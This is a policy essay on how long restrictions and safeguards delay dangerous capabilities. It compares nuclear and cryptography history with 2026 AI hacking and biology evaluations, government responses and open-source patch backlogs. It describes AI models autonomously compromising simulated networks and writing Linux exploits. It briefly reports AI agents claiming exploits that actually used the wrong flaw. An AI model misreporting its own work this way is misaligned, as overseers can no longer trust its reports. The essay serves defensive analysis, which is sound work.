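Public-key cryptography allows two people to communicate privately without first meeting to exchange a secret key. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. The secrecy had stopped mattering long before then, because American academics published the general idea in 1976 and a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977.

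GCHQ kept its secret for 24 years, but others had the capability after four. It also seems to have made little use of its lead. An agency that checks only whether its secret has leaked can badly overestimate how long it has kept the capability from others.

The American government then tried to restrict encryption itself, although anyone could read about the methods. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the attempt in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Officials limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code for one method on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

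### The cases compared

The delays in the table run from the start of the restriction unless otherwise noted. Each delay includes the time the work would have taken anyway, so the dates don't show how much time the restriction added.

| Case | What people restricted | Main brake | How long it held | How it ended | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Number of neutrons released | Secrecy | Weeks | Joliot published | None |
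| Fission papers, 1940 onwards | American research on reactors and bombs | Secrecy | Up to five years, less against Soviet spies | Espionage, then official publication in 1945 | The United States built the bomb first |
| Soviet bomb | Designs, uranium, equipment | All three | Four years after Hiroshima | New uranium, espionage and a huge industrial effort | Little; talks on international control failed |
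| British bomb | American designs | Secrecy and materials | Almost six years from Britain's decision to its test | British work | No clear benefit |
| Basic bomb design | Designs and weapons research | Secrecy | At most 22 years after 1945 | Open literature | Treaties and inspections |
| Gas centrifuge | Designs and equipment | Secrecy and materials | Roughly 10 to 30 years after 1960, depending on the country | Better engineering and Khan's network | Treaties and inspections |
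| Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons | Nothing specific to the cult | Skill | Never overcome | The cult turned to chemicals; police arrested its leaders | Police did not act in time |
| H5N1 papers | Experimental details | Secrecy | About six months | The journals published | New rules for research |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ's method | Secrecy | Four years | Independent discovery | Apparently little |

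A single result usually stayed secret for a few years at most once capable people elsewhere were working on the same problem. Delays of a decade or more came from the difficulty of getting materials or skill, and those also ended sooner for countries with money and determination. The cases are too few and too different to establish a typical delay, and historians tend to remember the dramatic ones.

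### Why the record can mislead

Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Controls can't account for the whole difference, because most countries never tried to build a bomb. Of the 21 centrifuge programmes Kemp studied, only one or two seem to have failed for lack of a competent organisation, so a government that tried to build centrifuges usually succeeded.

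On the other hand, the countries that tried were probably those with the best chance of success. Controls may have deterred others from starting by making the project look too slow and expensive, and those countries would not be among the 21. Peter Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and that Kemp's article is unlikely to settle the argument. The distinction matters for AI because a criminal has no alliance to lose and has signed no treaty, so the restraint that kept Italy and Sweden from building bombs may not apply to him.

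The record also leaves out successes that remain secret. Only a small circle knew of GCHQ's discovery before 1997, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions rest on programmes that eventually came to light, and competent secret programmes may be harder to find than clumsy ones. The true delays may therefore have been shorter than they appear.

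Secrecy can also shorten a delay by revealing that there is something to hide. In 1939 Szilard himself guessed what Joliot was working on after learning that a telegram, opened by a secretary by mistake, called Joliot's experiments secret. His guess was right, although the telegram may have concerned something else. Flerov had better evidence, because a whole field of research had vanished from the journals at once.

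### Which brakes apply to AI

The need for skilled people causes much less delay when an AI model can do the work by itself. Frank doubted that stolen blueprints would transfer the understanding of the people who drew them, but a copy of a model's weights has every ability of the original. Someone who downloads a model that can break into a computer network needs to know how to run it, which is much easier than learning to hack. The time nuclear programmes spent training specialists is therefore a poor guide to how long hacking skill will stay scarce.

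Laboratory work still requires skill, equipment and biological materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can act on these later steps whatever happens to the models. The historical failures are a better guide to this work, though a model that answers a novice's questions every day could replace some of the advice that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists lacked. Experiments would have to measure how much, since no earlier programme had anything similar.

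No input to AI is as essential as enriched uranium is to a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) identifies advanced chips as the nearest equivalent. Governments can restrict who buys these chips because their production depends on a few firms, notably TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that TSMC uses. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of the chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need.

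Chip controls also mainly restrict training, because creating a leading model takes far more chips than running it. Once somebody publishes the weights, the controls can limit how many copies attackers run, but they no longer keep the capability from them. Uranium controls differ because a government that obtains a bomb design still needs new uranium for every bomb.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restricting AI can gain a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to strengthen defences. Their estimate agrees with the measured frontier lag in hacking. They also observe that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear control system every few years, whereas they would have to keep extending AI controls as capabilities advance. This comparison may slightly overstate how stable the nuclear system was, since the centrifuge forced governments to rethink it too, although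 that change took decades.

AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a good reason to doubt that denying a rival country the best model would be decisive. The difference matters less for misuse, because a two-year-old model that can exploit a hospital's software remains dangerous until someone fixes the software.

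Flerov's inference is easier to make about AI companies, because they usually announce what they are withholding. When Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do, rival developers learned that current methods could produce such a model. OpenAI's comparable model followed too quickly to have been a response, but slower rivals may have benefited. The physicists of 1940 could keep quiet because they were not asking anyone to prepare, but a company that wants hospitals and banks to start repairing their software has to tell them why, and its competitors will hear it too.

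## How early the danger is seen and how fast institutions respond

A public warning about a dangerous model helps defenders only if it comes early enough and the people who hear it act on it.

### Capability tests as an alarm

AI companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities. Several companies also set thresholds of ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

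In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached it, but it can still be sensible to act on it. Suppose stricter filters would cost legitimate users the equivalent of $10 million, and would prevent $500 million of harm if the model were dangerous. The filters would be worth switching on if the probability of danger were above 2 per cent.

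If a company acted on warnings that each had a 2 per cent chance of being right, 49 in 50 would be false alarms. The company could relax its filters afterwards, but a hospital that had replaced its computers could not get its money back. After a few false alarms, the hospital's managers might stop listening. A low threshold therefore suits safeguards and cheap preparation, such as listing which machines are exposed to the internet. Expensive work needs stronger evidence, unless it would be worth doing anyway.

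It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Claude Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was harmless, because it had safeguards and criminals need time to organise.

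A late warning offsets the time a safeguard might gain. If the warning came four months later, the hospitals in the earlier example would be exposed for twelve months instead of eight. A safeguard that delayed attackers by four months would then only bring the exposure back to eight months.

### The biological alarm

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which include filters meant to block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice make such a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution. OpenAI had warned in February that its models were close to that level, which gave about five months' notice.

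Anthropic's 2026 thresholds separate help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). The company has kept protections in place against CB-1. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

Written tests can inform these judgements quickly, but they can also mislead. AISI found that experts scored 38 per cent on its biology questions and leading models scored far higher. But it also notes that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher could give in a laboratory.

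*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do in a laboratory with and without AI models. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one used in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have both internet access and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques.

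The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also tended to get further through each task. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

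So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would finish with AI and 12 per cent without. They overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks, and probably also how much AI would help.

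The AI group had Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, so the trial covered some of the models that had worried their developers. In hindsight, the warnings of 2025 look early, at least where novices are concerned, but defenders need early warnings to have time to prepare.

The trial is a poor guide to later models. In one task the AI group struggled because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a better model might get right. More practised users might also have got more help, since 40 per cent of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But a real attacker would also have to find a laboratory, obtain materials and combine all the steps, and the trial did not require participants to do any of this. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

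The trial's findings seem to conflict with a UK government press release issued a few months after the trial, in December 2025. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both could be true if AI helped a few people a great deal and most people very little. If one success could start a pandemic, those few people matter more than the average.

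Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after their first session, and by then the companies had released newer models. Such trials can show how far to trust quicker tests, but they cannot replace those tests as an early warning.

### The hacking alarm

Hacking tests are faster because a model can attempt the whole attack on a simulated network, or "range". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended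 networks, because the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

Mythos failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, one more than in an earlier count.

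AISI next spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the American company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range has software that detects attacks and a dedicated machine for administrators. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion.

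The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

However, AISI had accidentally made the test easier. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. Besides the lack of security staff, Help Net Security notes that AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and that the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones.

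In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

A reassuring test result can be misleading. Irregular had also evaluated GPT-6 Astra and found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months after the model's release, AISI reported that the model had taken over a hardened network in every attempt. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error may have helped the model. Either way, a hospital that relied only on Irregular's result could have overestimated how much time it had.

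### How sudden jumps shorten notice

AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

As a hypothetical example, a government might start warning hospitals when models can do one-hour tasks, and expect serious attacks once models can do 16-hour tasks. Task length would have to double four times between those points. The hospitals would have 32 months to prepare if each doubling took eight months, but only about 19 if each took 4.7 months. At the faster pace, they would lose another nine months if one new model achieved two doublings at once.

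Tests also become less informative as models approach the top score. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how much harder a task the model could complete. AISI has to build harder tests to find out, and building the Zero Energy test took about as long as the time between the releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

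Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra to become available during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Astra was released in September, so that lag would end between January and March. An organisation that first learned of the danger from AISI's December report would have one to three months' notice, compared with five to seven months for one that acted on OpenAI's August announcement.

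### Three earlier warnings

People had far longer to prepare for the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the 1990s, when they repaired their systems quickly. In 1998 President Clinton appointed a national coordinator, John Koskinen, and American agencies had to fix their most important systems by March 1999. Congress limited companies' legal liability for sharing information about their repairs. The Department of Commerce estimated the total American cost at about $100 billion.

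Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, especially because countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Those countries may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for others. The repairs probably prevented many failures, but nobody can say whether they were worth $100 billion.

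The move to post-quantum cryptography is a similar repair, but nobody knows when the failure will come. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect online banking. An attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, so secrets that must be kept for decades are already at risk.

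The US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024, eight years after inviting proposals. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to plan the switch by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Web traffic has moved faster because a few companies control the browsers and large networks. By late 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. A factory with hundreds of old control devices can't rely on a few companies to make the change for it.

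Pandemic warnings before 2020 led to limited action. In September 2019 an international panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. The British government had rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry later found that the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union had taken staff away from the work. Officials knew a pandemic was likely at some point but not when, and a minister who postponed pandemic preparations for a year would usually see no ill effect.

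### What governments and funders did in 2026

The American government responded to the new hacking models within months. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered his officials to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, and they launched it, as Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late. It collects reports of flaws, checks them and ranks them by urgency. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* reports that it was already receiving reports from several industries at launch.

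SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and that the government had not named an agency to run it day to day. The legal protections for companies that share information were authorised only until 30 September, 11 weeks after the launch, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a tool that the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury launched in August to sort the incoming reports. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the same month.

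Sorting reports may also be the wrong priority. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that every team he has worked with already had more repairs than it could complete. CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has more than 1,600 entries with mandatory deadlines for federal agencies, and Krell says that agencies are missing those deadlines. If he is right, setting a deadline and making an agency responsible for a repair is not enough when there are too few engineers to do it.

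The British response was mostly advice. In spring 2026, AISI and the NCSC explained in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* how defenders could use AI to secure systems and detect threats. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) issued guidance in June. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh urged organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, keep tested backups and disconnect old systems that nobody can repair or monitor. He also advised them to assume that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

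Haigh acknowledged that none of these measures was new. An organisation that has ignored the same advice for years is held back more by a lack of staff, money or interest than by a lack of warning, and a few more months may not change that. British diplomacy will also take time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, the same year Haigh expects open models to match Astra.

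Most of the new money came from companies. Anthropic put more than $100 million into its effort to secure critical software, and OpenAI later committed $1 billion to helping defenders. The largest sum was $5 billion from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat for a project called Lightwell. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Lightwell has 20,000 engineers and that, within about two months, the industry announced at least four other coalitions to repair open-source software. However, Lightwell mainly serves large companies that use Red Hat's products, including early adopters such as Goldman Sachs and Visa, rather than the organisations least able to help themselves.

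### What gets people to use the time

The Y2K repairs had a deadline, someone responsible for them, enough money and a way to check the work. The other efforts lacked at least one of these.

| Danger | Date | Who was responsible | Money | How to check the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | 1 January 2000 | Each organisation, with a national coordinator | About $100 billion in the United States | Set a test machine's clock forward |
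| Quantum code-breaking | Unknown, but official deadlines up to 2035 | A few companies for web traffic, many owners elsewhere | Mostly ordinary budgets | Check which encryption each system uses |
| Pandemics before 2020 | Unknown | Divided among departments | Often diverted to other needs | No agreed standard |
| AI hacking in 2026 | Estimated as 2027 for open models matching Astra | Each organisation, with Gold Eagle coordinating some American repairs | About $6 billion from companies | Easy for one repair, hard for a whole network |

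A known date gets people to start, but it can also make extra time less useful. If everyone had known in 1995 that the year 2000 would arrive 12 months late, many managers would have started work 12 months later. A regulator could keep φ high by basing hospitals' deadline on when attackers would get access without safeguards, and leaving it unchanged if the safeguards hold.

Defensive work needs to be checkable, because otherwise managers can report progress without making anyone safer. A regulator can verify that every hospital has installed a particular repair, but it can't verify that a hospital has finished "improving its resilience". Money for staff matters most where people already know what to do, as with the overdue repairs on CISA's list.

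### Whether safeguards breed complacency

Managers may postpone repairs when they hear that a dangerous model is restricted. The safeguard then does net harm only if the preparation time lost exceeds the delay. If a safeguard delays attackers by six months and a fifth of hospitals respond by postponing repairs for a year, hospitals lose an average of 2.4 months of preparation but still gain a net 3.6 months, so φ is 0.6. However, the hospitals that postponed repairs are exposed for six months longer than they would have been without the safeguard.

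The response to Mythos is some evidence against widespread complacency. Anthropic restricted the model in April, and by the end of July the American government had created Gold Eagle and the software industry had formed its coalitions. Trusted access to advanced models made the danger more obvious to at least two banks, which found more flaws in open-source software than they could fix and asked the security company Chainguard for help. Their request led to Athena, one of the coalitions.

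The comparison has an important gap because nobody knows how organisations would have reacted if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. A wave of damaging break-ins might have frightened them into working faster. The banks are also unusual because they could try such models themselves. A small hospital would have heard only that the model was dangerous and that Anthropic had restricted access to it.

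Complacency also has causes unrelated to safeguards. In 2019, governments had left much of their preparation for the next pandemic undone, even though no safeguard was holding it back. American officials after 1945 are a better example of a restriction encouraging delay, because they overestimated how long their controls would hold back the Soviet Union. Developers can make that mistake less likely by announcing when they expect attackers to have the same capability, as Haigh did for Astra, and by publishing an earlier date if open models catch up sooner.

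## Fixing software before attackers have the same models

Selected defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, probably about five months before attackers gained much of its ability to write exploits. How much safer defenders could make software in that time depended on remediation, the process of getting from a known flaw to a fix installed on the machines that need it. AI models have greatly sped up the early steps, but people still do most of the later work.

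### One flaw from discovery to installation

For about ten years, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most internet servers) had a flaw in how it accepted connections. It could release memory while a processor core was still reading it. An attacker who got their own data into that memory in time could, without a password, influence what the kernel did next. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the flaw, and Anthropic says Claude wrote an exploit that takes full control of some servers.

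The kernel's maintainers released the patch, which changed four lines of code, in mid-October. But many companies get Linux from a distributor such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, which has to add the patch to its own versions. Both distributors still listed theirs as vulnerable on 31 October. By early November the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and had seen someone scanning the internet, apparently for this flaw. Hackaday knew of no mass attacks yet. After the distributors finish, each server's owner still has to install the new version.

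Finding and confirming flaws now takes hours. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The later steps take weeks or months. The table combines OpenAI's run with Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026); a study by the security company Tuskira, which Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* summarises; and an estimate by Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

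| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Find 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel | 12 hours | OpenAI |
| Reproduce 1,724 of them | 30 hours | OpenAI |
| Maintainer acknowledges a report | About 5 hours (median) | Tuskira |
| Maintainer patches a serious flaw | 2 weeks on average | Anthropic |
| User tests the patch before installing it | 2 to 6 weeks, longer for embedded parts | Tuskira |
| Very large company patches a critical flaw | More than 40 days on average | Hellekson |
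| Whole path from private report to installed fix | 3 to 5 months | Tuskira |

The two-week average is probably too low, because it can include only flaws that maintainers have already patched. When Anthropic published the average, about six weeks after the project began, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Tuskira's three to five months is an estimate rather than a measurement, and both Tuskira and Red Hat sell products to worried companies. The times also vary widely. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for building web services, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

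### Ninety days of secrecy

Researchers who find a flaw normally practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the details later, usually after 90 days. If a patch is ready sooner, Anthropic follows the convention of waiting about 45 days after the patch's release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

This is an older form of deliberate delay, and the fixed limit helps to keep the conversion rate, φ, high because a company that ignores a report knows the details will come out anyway. Without a limit, it could put off the repair for as long as the researcher stayed silent. But Anthropic's policy allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has been checking how Anthropic applies the policy. In June, Garrity counted ten unpublished flaws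 already past the 90 days and 168 more that soon would be (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026).

Coordinated disclosure gives users time to install a patch, but it can't make them do so. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been secretly exploiting. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom.

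WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The patch for supported versions had been available for 59 days, two weeks longer than the 45-day convention. Each hospital stayed exposed after Microsoft released the patch until its own staff installed it.

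### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised defenders access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page also lists up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The project therefore had far more money for finding flaws than for paying the people who would have to repair them.

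The partners with their own engineers reported large gains. Within about a month, some 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla could fix the flaws itself, and most copies of Firefox update automatically. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 serious flaws the partners had fixed.

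Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, but only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated.

The table shows what happened to the open-source findings over the next few months. The earliest figures come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* and Garrity's June count. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and most of the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The last column counts the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws it has reported or plans to report.

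| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by the dashboard | Share of reported flaws patched | Fixed, by the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | About 18% | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 217 |

The dashboard and the ledger give very different numbers of repairs. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix. The ledger hides the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends, so a recently patched flaw may not yet appear there as fixed. This delay cannot explain the whole difference, because the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September, and a 45-day wait after those patches would have ended before November. Garrity found that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, and that its lists of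 flaws disagreed with each other, so many entries are probably out of date. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of patches may be higher than either count.

The project looks much worse when fixes are measured against all the candidates instead of the flaws reported. The 629 patched flaws are 12.4 per cent of those Anthropic had reported, but only 1.7 per cent of the candidates. The share of reported flaws is a fairer test of the maintainers, because nobody had told them about most of the candidates. Garrity's 217 fixes are 4.3 per cent of the reported flaws and just under 0.6 per cent of the candidates. An article about his count in Infosecurity Magazine (2026) wrongly gives 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13 per cent of the 5,276 valid entries in the ledger. They are 92 per cent of those entries and 13 per cent of the candidates.

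Repairs are falling further behind. Between early September and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 2,800 more flaws and maintainers patched about 200 more. At that pace, patching the 4,458 flaws still open in November would take more than three years. Not all of them will need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check and some of those will turn out to be harmless.

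### What a report costs a maintainer

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the first scan of the program by Anthropic's models, in May. The scan reported five flaws, of which he and his colleagues confirmed only one.

In November curl received 45 more reports from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five turned out to be low-severity flaws that attackers might be able to use, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three others described no bug, and the last was completely wrong: following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg still considers the reports high in quality, since 41 of the 45 identified something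 worth fixing. But some of the suggested patches needed so much work that people usually wrote the fix themselves, and 11 of the bugs were still open when he published.

A false report can take almost as long to investigate as a true one. If the flaw is real, maintainers must also judge its severity, write a patch, work out when it entered the code and write a public warning. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that this work filled almost all his days. The curl team stopped accepting reports for all of July so that its members could rest. By November the team had confirmed 81 flaws that year.

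Other projects are in a similar position. The team behind OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. The same magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list was almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

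At first, Anthropic's own checking was the slowest step in dealing with the open-source findings. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shortened its queue but left more checking to the maintainers. Finding flaws faster would do little for φ here, because the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

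### Shortening the queue

AI models can also write patches. OpenAI's system wrote one for each of the 948 Linux flaws it had exploited. But in an early run, its agents claimed 200 exploits, 20 of which used a different flaw from the one assigned, so OpenAI added an automatic check. Its researchers also review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

Automated patching works best when a company owns the code, because it can patch its own program without waiting for a volunteer. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. Tuskira estimated that maintainers were patching about one and a half of the Mythos findings a day at roughly the same time, though the flaws may not have been equally difficult. Companies still need people for this work. OpenAI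 involved more than 250 people in a recent effort to find and fix flaws in its own systems, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*.

Several industry coalitions are trying to help open-source projects. In June, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites and Chainguard launched Athena. Chainguard has promised $50 million and 100 engineers to open source, and wants to take over repairs when a project has no active maintainer. The coalitions can reduce the checking that volunteers have to do, particularly if they combine duplicate reports. But someone who understands the program still has to review an outsider's patch, unless users are willing to install a separate version.

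Users can save time by deciding which patches are urgent. In an example from Tuskira, a company has 1,200 copies of the web server nginx and learns of a critical flaw in it. Only three copies use the vulnerable feature, are reachable by outsiders and have no protective filter in front of them. The company needs to patch those three immediately, but it can test the patch properly before installing it on the rest.

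Some measures can protect systems before a patch exists. Server owners could protect themselves against the Linux flaw by switching off the rarely used connection feature that the exploit needed, though they also had to restart any programs already using it. Red Hat published firewall rules that block the data packets involved, which hardly any legitimate traffic contains. With measures like these, a company can protect itself within a day of hearing about a flaw, even if it needs months to install the patch.

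### Whether the flaws can run out

Finding and fixing flaws makes a program safer only to the extent that attackers would otherwise have found the same ones. Suppose a program has N flaws that are equally easy to find, and defenders fix n of them. If an attacker searches independently, the chance that a flaw he finds is one they have fixed is

n / N

Fixing 50 flaws makes half of an attacker's discoveries useless if a program has 100 flaws, but only one in 200 if it has 10,000. Security researchers call the flaws sparse in the first case and dense in the second.

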